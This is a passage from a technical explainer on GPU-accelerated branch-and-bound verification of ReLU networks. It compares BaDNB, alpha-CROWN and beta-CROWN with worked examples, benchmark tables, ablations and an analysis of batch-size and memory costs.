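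The same paper has the cleanest test of the bounding method, because nothing else in the search changes. Gurobi now ran on six CPU cores, each working on a different subproblem. The plain propagation in the last row takes the better of the bounds from CROWN and a similar method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, without any optimisation.

| Bounding method | Base: subproblems | Base: time each | Base: timed out | Deep: subproblems | Deep: time each | Deep: timed out |
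|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP, six cores | 7,014 | 193 ms | 25% | 848 | 923 ms | 7% |
| Proximal, GPU | 166,478 | 4.9 ms | 20% | 18,140 | 11.4 ms | 3% |
| Plain propagation, GPU | 725,628 | 3.3 ms | 66% | 382,353 | 5.4 ms | 53% |

Plain propagation bounded the most subproblems but solved the fewest properties. Even the LPs solved far more, although each one took about 60 times as long on the base network and 170 times as long on the deep one. High throughput was not enough, because the bounds also had to be tight enough to close the search tree.

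Plain propagation also saved little time per subproblem. CROWN computes a single output bound about a thousand times faster than the proximal solver does, but the whole step was only 1.5 times as fast on the base network and twice as fast on the deep one. This is probably because all three versions updated the intermediate bounds after every split, which takes the same time whichever method computes the final bound.

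### Cheaper bounds change the rest of the search

The 2021 paper introduced BaDNB (Branch and Dual Network Bound), which redesigned the other parts of branch and bound to suit these new compute requirements.

It computes intermediate bounds once, at the root, and the children inherit them. The neurons that the search has split are the only ones whose bounds still change. This loosens every relaxation below the root, but it was worth it:

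| Network | Update after every split | Root only |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 56,824 subproblems, 385 s | 97,219 subproblems, 329 s |
| Wide | 15,750 subproblems, 248 s | 43,953 subproblems, 230 s |
| Deep | 490 subproblems, 18.0 s | 534 subproblems, 11.4 s |

On the wide network, the tree nearly tripled in size, but the time per subproblem fell from 15.8 to 5.2 milliseconds, so the total time fell slightly. The deep network gained the most because its tree barely grew.

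Fast bounds also made a form of strong branching practical. BaDNB's rule, filtered smart branching, uses quickly computed scores to pick up to two candidate neurons in each layer, then bounds both children of every candidate with plain propagation, which was too loose to finish the verification but accurate enough to rank splits. It chooses the split whose worse child has the highest bound. The deep network has five layers of ReLUs, so one decision takes at most 20 extra bounds, all computed in the batch. With the proximal solver and the older treatment of intermediate bounds, this rule cut the deep network's average from 15,443 subproblems and 234 seconds to 1,702 subproblems and 32 seconds. The graph neural network of Lu and Kumar, retrained for this solver, needed 3,959 subproblems and 88 seconds.

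The last change concerns how long the solver should run on each batch. More iterations give tighter bounds, with diminishing returns. Splitting has diminishing returns too, since splits deep in the tree raise the bound less than splits near the root. Let $i$ be a moving average of how much the bound rises from parent to child, and let $\Delta$ be the rise from moving to the next, longer setting of the solver, measured on a test subproblem near the top of the tree. If the two settings take times $t_1$ and $t_2$, BaDNB switches to the longer one when

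$$i < \Delta \cdot \frac{t_1}{t_2}.$$

So the verifier starts with loose, fast bounds and switches to tighter ones once splits stop helping much. This reduced the average time from 230 to 166 seconds on the wide network and by less than a tenth on the other two.

With all these changes, BaDNB took 10.5 seconds per property on the deep network, while BaBSR with LPs on six cores took 783. The difference in speed was even larger on a network with 16,643 ReLUs. BaBSR with LPs bounded only 32 subproblems per property, at about 40 seconds each, and timed out on 25.6% of the properties. BaDNB bounded 2,064 per property, at 0.1 seconds each, and timed out on 4.9%.

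### Optimising the slopes

Xu and colleagues started from bound propagation. On their poster, they put its speed at about 100 times that of an LP verifier. Its weakness was the slopes, which CROWN sets with a fixed rule. But the final bound is a formula in the slopes, built from matrix products and one minimum over a box, so deep-learning software can automatically compute its gradient with respect to every slope $\alpha$. The method, which later work calls α-CROWN, takes a small step that raises the bound, clips each slope to the range from 0 to 1, and repeats. On the two-neuron network, the slopes start at 1 and 0 and move towards each other, just as the multipliers did in the Lagrangian solver.

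With fixed intermediate bounds and no splits, optimizing the slopes can at best match the LP bound. But the intermediate bounds need not be fixed, because they also come from bound propagation and depend on the slopes in earlier layers. The gradient accounts for this dependence, so a step can tighten $l$ and $u$ for neurons in the middle of the network, which shrinks their triangles and raises the final bound. An LP can't do this because its triangles need numbers for $l$ and $u$ before the solver starts. If $l$ and $u$ were variables, the upper side $u(h-l)/(u-l)$ would no longer be linear.

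A third layer on the two-neuron network shows the effect. Let $s = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ with $x \in [-1,1]$, and let

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(s + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s + 0.5) - 0.4.$$

Since $s$ is never negative, both new ReLUs return their inputs and $f$ is always 0.1. If the first-layer slopes are fixed at 1 and 0 when the verifier computes the intermediate bounds, the lower bound on $s$ is $-1$, and the computed range of $s + 0.5$ is $-0.5$ to 1.5. The verifier therefore treats that neuron as unstable and relaxes it to a triangle, whose upper side allows an output of 0.75 at $s = 0$, where the real output is 0.5. An LP with this triangle returns $1 - 0.75 - 0.4 = -0.15$ and fails to prove the property, even though it adds no error in the first layer. If gradient steps make the two slopes equal, the lower bound on $s$ becomes 0, the neuron no longer needs a triangle, and propagation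 returns the exact value of 0.1.

Xu and colleagues plotted the LP and propagation bounds for one real problem. The LP bound was much tighter than propagation with CROWN's default slopes. Optimising the slopes soon made propagation tighter than that LP, but a new LP built on the improved intermediate bounds was slightly tighter still. So propagation's advantage over the first LP came from better intermediate bounds. LP-based verifiers could have used these too, but they usually took their intermediate bounds from unoptimised propagation or a weaker method.

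### The algorithm of *Fast and Complete*

The verifier runs the usual loop on batches of $n$ subproblems:

1. Bound the original problem, with 100 gradient steps on the slopes.
2. Take $n$ subproblems off the list, or all of them if there are fewer, and use a batched version of BaBSR's rule to choose a neuron to split in each.
3. Split each subproblem into two children.
4. Bound all the children together on the GPU, with at most 10 gradient steps. Stop early if the bounds become positive or no longer improve.
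5. Discard the children that are now proved and put the others on the list.
6. If the list has grown beyond 12,000 subproblems, bound them with LPs, using the intermediate bounds from the optimised propagation.

The loop ends when no subproblem has a negative lower bound or when the verifier finds a counterexample. In step 6, if an LP closes a subproblem, the verifier then tries an LP on its parent. Closing the parent removes every subproblem below it, including siblings that would otherwise need their own LPs.

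Xu and colleagues set $n$ to 400 for the base network and 200 for the others. In the printed algorithm, $n$ counts parents, so a batch of 400 produces 800 children. The text instead describes $n$ as the number of bounds computed at once, so $n = 400$ would mean 200 parents. The limit of 12,000 came from the memory of their GPU, an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti.

The LPs make the search complete. Branch and bound with propagation alone is incomplete because propagation ignores the split constraints (Theorem 3.1). The proof is the earlier example of two identical ReLUs. The search is complete if an LP detects every empty leaf, where a leaf is a subproblem with no unstable neurons left to split (Theorem 3.2). The LP is exact at a leaf because no triangle relaxations remain.

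The proof then assumes that propagation is exact on all nonempty leaves, but this is not always true. On the two-neuron network's leaf with $x \ge 0$, propagation returns $-0.5$ instead of 0.5. The verifier avoids this problem because its LP calls compute a bound as well as checking whether the leaf is empty.

### What each subproblem cost

Xu and colleagues compared their verifier with BaBSR and with a separately released version of the Lagrangian verifier. Each had one CPU core and one GPU, although BaBSR's LPs ran only on the CPU. Dividing the average time by the average number of branches gives the cost of each branch:

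| Problems | Verifier | Time | Branches | Time per branch | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, medium | BaBSR with LPs | 1,335 s | 1,471 | 908 ms | 0% |
| Base, medium | Lagrangian | 52 s | 6,482 | 8.0 ms | 0.4% |
| Base, medium | Optimised propagation | 42 s | 9,233 | 4.6 ms | 0% |
| Base, hard | BaBSR with LPs | 2,875 s | 1,843 | 1,560 ms | 35.2% |
| Base, hard | Lagrangian | 628 s | 91,880 | 6.8 ms | 13.4% |
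| Base, hard | Optimised propagation | 634 s | 96,755 | 6.6 ms | 13.0% |
| Wide | BaBSR with LPs | 3,326 s | 455 | 7,309 ms | 50.3% |
| Wide | Lagrangian | 511 s | 45,855 | 11.1 ms | 11.4% |
| Wide | Optimised propagation | 375 s | 53,481 | 7.0 ms | 8.5% |
| Deep | BaBSR with LPs | 2,855 s | 365 | 7,822 ms | 54.0% |
| Deep | Lagrangian | 230 s | 6,721 | 34 ms | 4.4% |
| Deep | Optimised propagation | 82 s | 1,439 | 57 ms | 1.6% |

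On the hard problems for the base network, optimised propagation went through about 52 times as many branches as BaBSR, at about 240 times the rate, and took 4.5 times less time. Runs that hit the one-hour limit distort all three ratios, because they count only the time and branches used before the cutoff, however far they were from finishing. If each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, timeouts account for about 468 seconds of the GPU verifier's 634-second average, and the properties it solved took about 190 seconds on average. The same calculation gives about 2,480 seconds for the properties BaBSR solved, which fits the benchmark's definition of hard problems as those that take BaBSR more than 2,400 seconds. The speedup on properties that both verifiers solved was therefore probably well above 4.5 times.

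The medium problems are a fairer comparison, since neither verifier timed out on any of them. The GPU verifier needed 6.3 times as many branches on these problems, but it processed them 199 times as fast and finished in 1/32 of the time.

The results were closer against the Lagrangian verifier. The two methods performed almost equally on the hard base problems, and optimised propagation did better on the wide network mainly because each branch took less computation. Xu and colleagues note that the Lagrangian solver typically needs hundreds of iterations for a subproblem, while theirs uses at most 10.

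On the deep network, by contrast, optimised propagation bounded only about 18 branches per second, while the Lagrangian verifier bounded about 29. Optimised propagation still finished 2.8 times sooner because it needed 4.7 times fewer branches, plausibly because better intermediate bounds matter more in a deeper network, where looseness in the early layers passes through more triangle relaxations. Its small search trees may also partly explain its low rate. A search that starts with one subproblem needs at least eight rounds of splitting to fill a batch of 200, and for many properties the search may have ended before then.

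### Separating the algorithm from the hardware

Xu and colleagues also switched off each half of their method in turn. These are the average times in seconds:

| Version | Base, easy | Base, medium | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with LPs | 522 | 1,335 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Batches, slopes not optimised | 587 | 1,470 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Optimised slopes, no batches | 94 | 362 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
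| Both | 12 | 42 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

Batching without optimised slopes was slower than BaBSR on every set of problems, even on a GPU. The Oxford group's test of plain propagation gave the same result with different code. Optimised slopes without batching were two to ten times as fast as BaBSR. Adding batching made verification about eight times faster again on the easy and medium problems, and two to four times faster on the rest, where timeouts again narrow the gap between the averages.

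A factor of eight is small for a batch of 400, partly because even one subproblem gives the GPU substantial parallel work, since its intermediate bounds involve thousands of neurons. Small trees also leave many batches partly empty.

The version without batches still ran on the GPU, so this experiment does not show how much the GPU itself contributed. To measure that, Xu and colleagues ran their verifier on CPUs alone. On a single core, it was still significantly faster than BaBSR and about as fast as the strongest LP-based competitor, which uses a version of Lu and Kumar's learned splitting rule that keeps training on a GPU during the search. Adding cores sped up the verifier less than proportionally, and even eight cores were far slower than one core with a GPU, especially on the wide and deep networks.

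These runs give a rough breakdown of the speedup on the easy problems, where only a general-purpose integer-programming baseline timed out. The learned-rule verifier took 207 seconds on average. If the single-core version took about as long, replacing LPs with optimised propagation made the search about 2.5 times as fast on the same CPU. Moving to a GPU and bounding one subproblem at a time roughly doubled the speed again. Batching gave the remaining factor of eight, so it accounted for most of the GPU's speedup.

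## 2021: split constraints without a linear program in β-CROWN

The verifier of Xu and colleagues still needed LPs to enforce split constraints. The Lagrangian solver enforced them on the GPU but converged slowly. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) puts the constraints into the backward pass, using one extra number per split.

### One multiplier per split

For each neuron $j$, let $s_j = -1$ if the search has imposed $h_j \ge 0$, $s_j = +1$ if it has imposed $h_j \le 0$, and $s_j = 0$ if it has not split the neuron. Every split constraint then has the same form, $s_j h_j \le 0$.

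The backward pass begins as in CROWN. Replacing the last layer of ReLUs with straight lines gives

$$f \ge \sum_j w_j d_j h_j + c,$$

where $d_j$ is the slope of the line for neuron $j$. For a split neuron, $d_j$ is 1 or 0. β-CROWN now attaches a multiplier $\beta_j \ge 0$ to each split constraint and adds $\beta_j s_j h_j$ to the sum:

$$\min_{x \,\in\, \text{subproblem}} f(x) \;\ge\; \min_x \max_{\beta \ge 0} \sum_j (w_j d_j + \beta_j s_j)\, h_j + c.$$

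Maximizing over the multipliers $\beta$ enforces the constraints. At a point that satisfies them all, the added terms are zero or negative, so the maximum is at $\beta = 0$ and the objective is unchanged. At a point that violates constraint $j$, the added term grows without limit as $\beta_j$ grows, so that point can't be the minimum.

This form is no easier to compute, because the best $\beta$ is different at each $x$. Weak duality allows the minimum and maximum to trade places:

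$$\min_x \max_{\beta \ge 0} \phi(x,\beta) \;\ge\; \max_{\beta \ge 0} \min_x \phi(x,\beta).$$

For any particular $\beta$, the value $\phi(x,\beta)$ is at most the maximum over all multipliers at that $x$, so its minimum over $x$ cannot exceed the left-hand side. After the swap, one list of multipliers applies to every $x$, and $w_j d_j + \beta_j s_j$ is an ordinary row of coefficients. The pass multiplies this row by the layer's weight matrix, relaxes the layer before, adds that layer's multipliers and swaps again. At the input, the result is

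$$\min f \;\ge\; \max_{\beta \ge 0} \min_{x \in \mathcal{C}} \; (a + P\beta)^\top x + q^\top \beta + c.$$

The matrix $P$ and the vector $q$ describe how the multipliers change the coefficients and the constant. For a box with centre $x_0$ and half-width $\epsilon$, the inner minimum again has a closed form:

$$g(\beta) = -\epsilon\,\lVert a + P\beta \rVert_1 + (P^\top x_0 + q)^\top \beta + a^\top x_0 + c,$$

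where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. With $\beta = 0$ this is CROWN's bound. The only new arithmetic in the pass is one addition per split neuron, so its asymptotic complexity is the same as CROWN's.

Take the branch $x \ge 0$ of the two-neuron network $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + 0.5$, with the second neuron still relaxed and its slope fixed at 0. Plain propagation gives $f(x) \ge x + 0.5$ and a bound of $-0.5$, as before. The split constraint has $s = -1$, so β-CROWN adds $-\beta x$:

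$$f(x) \ge (1-\beta)\,x + 0.5, \qquad g(\beta) = 0.5 - |1-\beta|.$$

At $\beta = 1$ the terms in $x$ cancel and the bound is 0.5, the true minimum on this branch.

The same trick works when the constraint cuts the box diagonally. Suppose the backward pass ends with $2x - y$ on the square where both inputs lie in $[-1,1]$, and the split constraint is $x - y \ge 0$. Without the constraint, the minimum is $-3$ at the corner $(-1, 1)$, which is outside the subproblem. Adding $-\beta(x-y)$ gives $(2-\beta)x + (\beta-1)y$, whose minimum over the square is $-|2-\beta| - |\beta-1|$. Any $\beta$ between 1 and 2 raises this to $-1$, the exact minimum over the subproblem's half of the square.

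### Why the optimiser can stop at any time

Any $\beta \ge 0$ gives a valid bound. Inside the subproblem every added term is at most zero, so the linear function stays below $f$. The function may rise above $f$ elsewhere, but the bound only has to hold inside the subproblem. In the two-neuron example, $\beta = 3$ gives $-1.5$, which is valid but too loose to be useful. Because every step gives a valid bound, the verifier can stop after any number of steps and keep the best one so far. The argument doesn't depend on the constraint coming from a split, and *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) extends the derivation to arbitrary linear constraints across layers.

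The verifier improves the multipliers by repeatedly taking a step along the gradient of the bound and resetting any negative $\beta_j$ to 0. With the slopes fixed, $g$ is concave in $\beta$, so any local maximum is global. Wang and colleagues optimise the slopes in the same steps. If the second neuron's slope in the example is $\alpha$ instead of 0, the bound becomes $0.5 - |1-\alpha-\beta|$, and raising either variable improves it until $\alpha+\beta=1$. Because every starting point gives a valid bound, a verifier can start a child from its parent's multipliers, as the Lagrangian solver did, or from the average of earlier ones, as Zhou and colleagues do in GEAR.

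### The LP bound and completeness

If the intermediate bounds are fixed, the best $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give exactly the bound of the LP with all split constraints included. The $\beta_j$ are the LP's dual variables for those constraints. Each slope is $\alpha = \gamma/(\gamma+\mu)$, where $\gamma$ and $\mu$ are the dual variables for $g \ge h$ and $g \ge 0$. Simplex therefore computes the same bound that β-CROWN approaches from below, and β-CROWN has a usable bound at every step.

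β-CROWN can also beat that LP by tightening the intermediate bounds, since each of these is itself a β-CROWN bound with its own slopes and multipliers. On the 3,172-ReLU base network, optimizing separate slopes for both bounds of every hidden neuron could take 4.8 million variables per subproblem. Wang and colleagues share one set of slopes among all neurons in a layer, which cuts the number to about 10,000. In their experiments, they computed intermediate bounds only at the root, as BaDNB did, and below it updated only the bounds of split neurons, so any advantage over an LP comes from the root.

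Branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete for ReLU networks. Once the search has split every unstable neuron in a subproblem, the network is linear there and no relaxation slopes remain, so the bound is a concave function of $\beta$ alone. Gradient ascent reaches the maximum if a line search chooses the step lengths, and that maximum equals the LP's answer, which is exact when the network is linear. This removes the gap that plain propagation left on nonempty leaves.

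Empty subproblems need no separate check because, as in the Lagrangian solver, their bound can grow without limit. For example, the contradictory splits $x \le 0$ and $x - 0.5 \ge 0$ add the terms $\beta_1 x - \beta_2 (x - 0.5)$. When both multipliers equal $t$, these terms sum to $0.5t$, which grows with $t$.

The completeness guarantee depends on running the optimiser to convergence on up to $2^N$ pieces for $N$ unstable neurons. A fixed number of steps does not satisfy this condition, so an empty subproblem may remain after a round because its multipliers have not grown enough. This lengthens the run but never produces a false proof. According to Wang and colleagues, most real runs either finish or time out before the search splits every unstable neuron. They also note that completeness is hard to guarantee for activation functions without linear pieces.

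### Tightness as a number of iterations

Each iteration consists of one backward bound pass and one gradient pass through it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that a bound pass takes about as long as the gradient pass of ordinary neural-network training. Wang and colleagues ran 20 iterations with the Adam optimiser, using step sizes of 0.1 for the slopes and 0.05 for the multipliers, both shrinking by 2% per iteration. A round therefore takes about 20 bound passes and 20 gradient passes, however difficult the subproblems are.

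The whole batch shares those passes. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, the verifier picked 1,024 parents per round and bounded their 2,048 children together. On other networks, it picked between 8 and 4,096 parents per round, on a GPU with 24 GB of memory.

The iteration count sets how tight the bounds are. In the two-neuron example, with the slope held at 0 and the step sizes above, the bound on the branch $x \ge 0$ rises like this:

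| Iterations | β | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 0.24 | −0.26 |
| 10 | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| 12 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The verifier can discard this subproblem if it runs 12 iterations, but has to split it again if it stops at 10. If it also optimizes the slope, four iterations are enough to discard the subproblem. Doubling the number of iterations roughly doubles the computation per node.

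One way to choose the number of iterations is to plot the root's bound against it and stop near the bend in the curve, as *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* describes for its own solvers. Users now set the number for each problem. GenBaB's *ml4acopf/config.yaml*, a settings file for a power grid benchmark, specifies 50 iterations and a batch size of 64. By default, auto_LiRPA, the library behind the current verifier, α,β-CROWN, keeps the best bound from any saved iteration and may stop after 10 iterations without improvement, according to its *Bound Options* documentation.

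Only neuron splits need multipliers, because splitting the input box leaves a smaller box that plain bound propagation can handle. For the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the developers' settings, as reproduced by MathWorks, use plain CROWN with a batch size of 1,000. Li and colleagues also split the input box for control problems with few inputs, and bound tens of thousands of subproblems at once.

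### Comparison with other verifiers

Wang and colleagues tested the verifier on 100 properties for each of the base, wide and deep CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per property. It ran on one CPU core and one NVIDIA RTX 3090. The figures for the other verifiers come from their own papers or from the 2020 competition report, so the hardware varies. Each cell gives the mean time, the mean number of branches and the share of properties that timed out.

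| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with LPs | 2,368 s; 1,021; 36% | 2,871 s; 813; 49% | 2,751 s; 401; 39% |
| Learned splits with LPs | 1,795 s; 565; 33% | 1,367 s; 373; 15% | 1,055 s; 132; 4% |
| Lagrangian, BaBSR splits | 808 s; 195,480; 20% | 506 s; 74,203; 10% | 266 s; 12,723; 4% |
| *Fast and Complete* | 695 s; 119,523; 17% | 496 s; 80,520; 9% | 106 s; 2,455; 1% |
| Active sets, BaBSR splits | 382 s; 12,005; 7% | 166 s; 2,233; 3% | 190 s; 2,492; 2% |
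| BaDNB | 309 s; 38,239; 7% | 166 s; 11,214; 4% | 10.5 s; 368; 0% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR splits | 226 s; 509,609; 6% | 118 s; 217,691; 3% | 6.1 s; 205; 0% |
| β-CROWN, filtered smart branching | 118 s; 208,018; 3% | 78 s; 116,913; 2% | 5.7 s; 41; 0% |

On the base network, the last version explored 204 times as many branches as BaBSR with LPs, at about 4,100 times the rate, and its mean time was 20 times lower. If each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, the three properties it failed to solve account for 108 seconds of its 118-second mean, and the other 97 took about 10 seconds each. By the same calculation, the 64 properties that BaBSR solved took about 28 minutes each. The three failed runs probably also account for most of the branches, so the rate of about 1,760 branches per second mainly describes long searches with full batches. On the deep network, where searches averaged only 41 branches,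 each branch took 138 milliseconds.

The active-sets verifier runs on GPUs and uses a tighter relaxation than the triangle. With the same splitting rule on the base network, it needed 1/42 as many branches as β-CROWN, but each branch took about 70 times as long. β-CROWN therefore finished sooner, though by less than a factor of two, and differences in hardware could account for some of that gap. ERAN, which computes tight bounds on CPUs, averaged 806 seconds on the base network in the 2020 competition but timed out on only 5% of the properties, less often than any GPU verifier in the comparison except β-CROWN with filtered smart branching.

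Wang and colleagues also ran their verifier without the GPU:

| Hardware | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CPU core | 249 s; 7,886; 4% | 178 s; 2,750; 4% | 47 s; 41; 0% |
| 16 CPU cores | 223 s; 10,271; 4% | 172 s; 4,087; 4% | 44 s; 41; 0% |
| 1 GPU | 118 s; 208,018; 3% | 78 s; 116,913; 2% | 5.7 s; 41; 0% |

On a single core, the algorithm was already more than nine times as fast as the published result for BaBSR on the base network. The GPU processed branches about 56 times as fast as the core, but solved only one more property out of 100. It mainly reduced the average time on properties that both could solve, from 110 seconds to about 10. The hardest properties need far larger trees, and a rate 56 times higher adds fewer than six levels to the complete binary tree that can be searched in the same time.

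### How much the multipliers contributed

An ablation switches parts of a method off one at a time. In this one, "joint" means the verifier also optimised the intermediate bounds. Every version used filtered smart branching.

| Optimised variables | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 234 s; 233,234; 6% | 148 s; 113,017; 4% | 5.8 s; 260; 0% |
| β | 174 s; 163,037; 4% | 103 s; 86,571; 2% | 5.7 s; 135; 0% |
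| α and β | 140 s; 133,346; 3% | 91 s; 73,713; 2% | 5.2 s; 100; 0% |
| α, joint | 164 s; 160,059; 4% | 149 s; 115,510; 4% | 8.6 s; 66; 0% |
| β, joint | 163 s; 150,631; 4% | 89 s; 72,480; 2% | 8.4 s; 52; 0% |
| α and β, joint | 118 s; 208,018; 3% | 78 s; 116,913; 2% | 5.7 s; 41; 0% |

Optimising β alone beat optimising α alone on every network, although the joint versions were almost tied on the base network. Adding β to α without joint optimisation cut the base network's timeouts from six to three, which accounts for the whole drop in mean time. The deep network gives the clearest measure of tree size because no run on it timed out. There, β reduced the average number of branches from 260 to 100 without joint optimisation and from 66 to 41 with it. The time hardly changed in the first case, probably because work at the root took up most of the five or six seconds.

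The method in the fourth row is close to the algorithm of *Fast and Complete*, but runs in the new code with a better splitting rule and more slope variables. It took 164 seconds on the base network, compared with 695 in the original results. Most of the improvement over the older verifier therefore came from the implementation, the splitting rule and the hardware. The multipliers reduced the mean time by a further factor of 1.4 and removed the need for an LP solver.

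### Stopping the search early

At any point in the search, the lowest bound among the open subproblems is a valid bound for the original problem, so an unfinished search still gives a result. Wang and colleagues used this to compare many loose bounds with one tight bound. The tightest alternative was a semidefinite program, a relaxation that can be tighter than an LP but takes much longer to solve. It also ran on a GPU and needed two to three hours for a single property, while the branch-and-bound verifiers stopped after three minutes. The table gives the share of 200 test images that each method verified and the mean time per image. The last column gives an upper limit on the share that any method could verify, which is the share of images that an attack failed to break.

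| Network | One LP | Semidefinite program | Search without β | Search with β | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 14.0%, 40 s | 43.4%, over 20 h | 66.0%, 49 s | 70.5%, 21 s | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5%, 977 s | 32.8%, over 25 h | 38.5%, 64 s | 46.5%, 32 s | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 25.0%, 95 s | 39.6%, over 25 h | 33.0%, 79 s | 41.5%, 50 s | 53.0% |

These LPs used jointly optimised intermediate bounds, so they were about as tight as a single triangle relaxation gets, but a few minutes of splitting still verified far more images than they did. On the third network, the search did better than the semidefinite program only when it enforced the split constraints.

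Wang and colleagues still found slow, tight bounds helpful at the root of the search for four small fully connected MNIST networks, with 100 or 200 neurons per layer. They used 80% of the time limit to compute some of the intermediate bounds with Gurobi's mixed-integer solver on 16 CPU threads, then started the search on the GPU. The whole search reuses those bounds, so they are computed only once. Wang and colleagues found this approach impractical for much larger networks.

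## How batch size and GPU memory set the cost of a subproblem

β-CROWN's cost per branch ranged from 0.57 milliseconds on the base network to 138 on the deep one, where searches were so short that each branch carried a large share of the work at the root and few rounds can have come close to filling a batch of 1,024. The cost of a subproblem depends heavily on how many others share its round.

### The cost of one round

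A simplified model treats the time for a round as a straight line in the batch size:

$$\text{time for one round} = a + bB, \qquad \text{cost per subproblem} = \frac{a}{B} + b.$$

Here $B$ is the number of parents picked, and $b$ includes the work on both children of each parent. The constant $a$ is the fixed time per round, which doesn't depend on the number of subproblems. The CPU has to launch each GPU operation separately, and 20 gradient steps through several layers can easily need thousands of launches. The GPU also has to read the network's weights from its memory for every matrix product, which takes as long for one row of coefficients as for a hundred.

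The ablation by Xu and colleagues gives a rough value for $a$. On the easier problems, batches of 400 made their verifier about eight times as fast as bounding one parent at a time. If every batch had been full, then $(a+b)/(a/400+b) = 8$, so $a \approx 7b$. A subproblem would then take $8b$ alone, an average of $2b$ in a batch of 7, and about $1.1b$ in a batch of 64. Many of the real batches were partly empty, so $a/b$ is probably higher and the gains probably continue to larger batches. Faster GPUs also raise $a/b$, because extra arithmetic units reduce $b$ but don't make the CPU launch operations any sooner.

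In practice, adding rows to a batch takes almost no extra time while the GPU has idle units. Once all its units are busy, the GPU is saturated. Doubling the batch then doubles the time for the round, so the time per subproblem stops falling.

Arithmetic seems to account for very little of $b$, even in full batches. On the base network, a backward pass takes roughly 310,000 multiplications and as many additions per subproblem. Twenty iterations with gradients take perhaps 40 million operations, which an RTX 3090, at its peak of about 36 trillion per second, could do in about a microsecond. β-CROWN averaged 570 microseconds per subproblem. Scoring the candidate splits takes extra passes, but memory traffic and bookkeeping probably account for most of the difference.

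### How much tightness has to save

On a GPU as on a CPU, a method that multiplies the per-node cost by $k$ has to divide the number of subproblems by more than $k$. What changed with GPUs is the size of $k$ for a given amount of extra work. On the hard base-network problems in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, an LP node took 1.56 seconds and a GPU node 6.6 milliseconds. Suppose some tightening takes an extra 0.1 seconds per node:

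| | Before | After | $k$ | Share of nodes it must remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP on a CPU | 1.56 s | 1.66 s | 1.06 | 6% |
| Bound propagation on a GPU | 6.6 ms | 106.6 ms | 16 | 94% |

The same rule can be written in terms of the bound itself. Suppose that every split raises the lower bound by about $i$, and that the tightening raises it by $\delta$ at every node. In a full binary tree, the tightening removes $\delta/i$ levels and divides the number of nodes by $2^{\delta/i}$, so it saves time when

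$$\delta > i \log_2 k.$$

For the LP verifier, the tightening has to raise the bound by about a tenth as much as one split does, while for the GPU verifier it has to raise the bound by as much as four splits do.

Higher throughput also adds few levels to the search tree, because the depth of a full tree grows only with the logarithm of its node count. In an hour, the LP verifier can bound about 2,300 nodes, enough for a full binary tree of 11 levels. The GPU verifier can bound about 545,000, enough for 19 levels, so a rate about 240 times as high adds eight levels. Real trees are not full, and a search that goes deep in only a few places gains more levels there. But if most paths need another 30 splits, no plausible increase in speed will be enough to finish the search.

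This assumes that tightening adds 0.1 seconds per node, as it would if a CPU tightened the subproblems one at a time. If the tightening runs on the GPU and adds 0.1 seconds to a round of 400 parents, it adds only 0.25 milliseconds per parent, and $k$ is only 1.04. Later verifiers provided a test of the rule for this batched case.

A verifier can also reserve the slow method for a few subproblems. In each round, the GEAR solver of Zhou and colleagues picks the 16 boxes with the lowest bounds and solves LPs for them on up to eight CPU threads, if the problem is small enough. If each LP took 0.1 seconds, this would add 0.2 seconds to the round, or about 0.2 milliseconds per box in a batch of 1,024.

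A tighter method can require more memory as well as more time. If it doubles the memory per subproblem, the largest possible batch shrinks by half, and each subproblem's share of $a$ doubles.

### What fills the memory

The weights usually take up a small part of the GPU memory used, because all subproblems share one copy. Most of the memory holds separate data for each subproblem.

Some of the memory holds the rows of coefficients in the backward pass. For one output of the base network, the row that reaches the input has 3,072 numbers. At four bytes per number in single precision, that is 12 kilobytes, or 25 megabytes for 2,048 children. Recomputing the intermediate bounds takes far more memory, because every hidden neuron then counts as an output and needs its own row. With 3,172 rows of up to 3,072 numbers, one subproblem could need 39 megabytes and the whole batch 80 gigabytes, more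 than three times the memory of the GPU in the β-CROWN experiments. A verifier can process the neurons in smaller groups, but that requires more launches. Computing the intermediate bounds only at the root saves both memory and time.

*Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (2023) describes the same problem for a method that passes linear inequalities forward through the network. Plain intervals need two numbers per neuron, while linear coefficients need memory proportional to the number of inputs, so the GPU program has to run fewer threads in each block to stay within the memory limit.

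In a convolutional network, a neuron in an early layer depends on only a small window of the image. Its coefficients are zero everywhere else, so a verifier can leave those zeros out. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, which documents a MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN, lists an efficient "patches" mode as the default for convolutions and a slower "matrix" mode that works on more architectures.

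Optimising the bound takes more memory than plain CROWN, which can discard a layer's coefficients once the pass has moved on to the preceding layer. To compute a gradient, the verifier has to keep the results from every layer until the gradient pass has used them.

The slopes $\alpha$ take up the rest. Their number grows with the number of layers, the number of outputs being bounded, the batch size and the number of neurons. It depends on the number of layers because a separate backward pass can start at each layer, and each pass has its own best slopes. The optimiser needs each slope's value, its gradient and the two running averages that Adam maintains. By default, auto_LiRPA also saves the slopes and multipliers from the best iteration.

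### Measurements on two kinds of network

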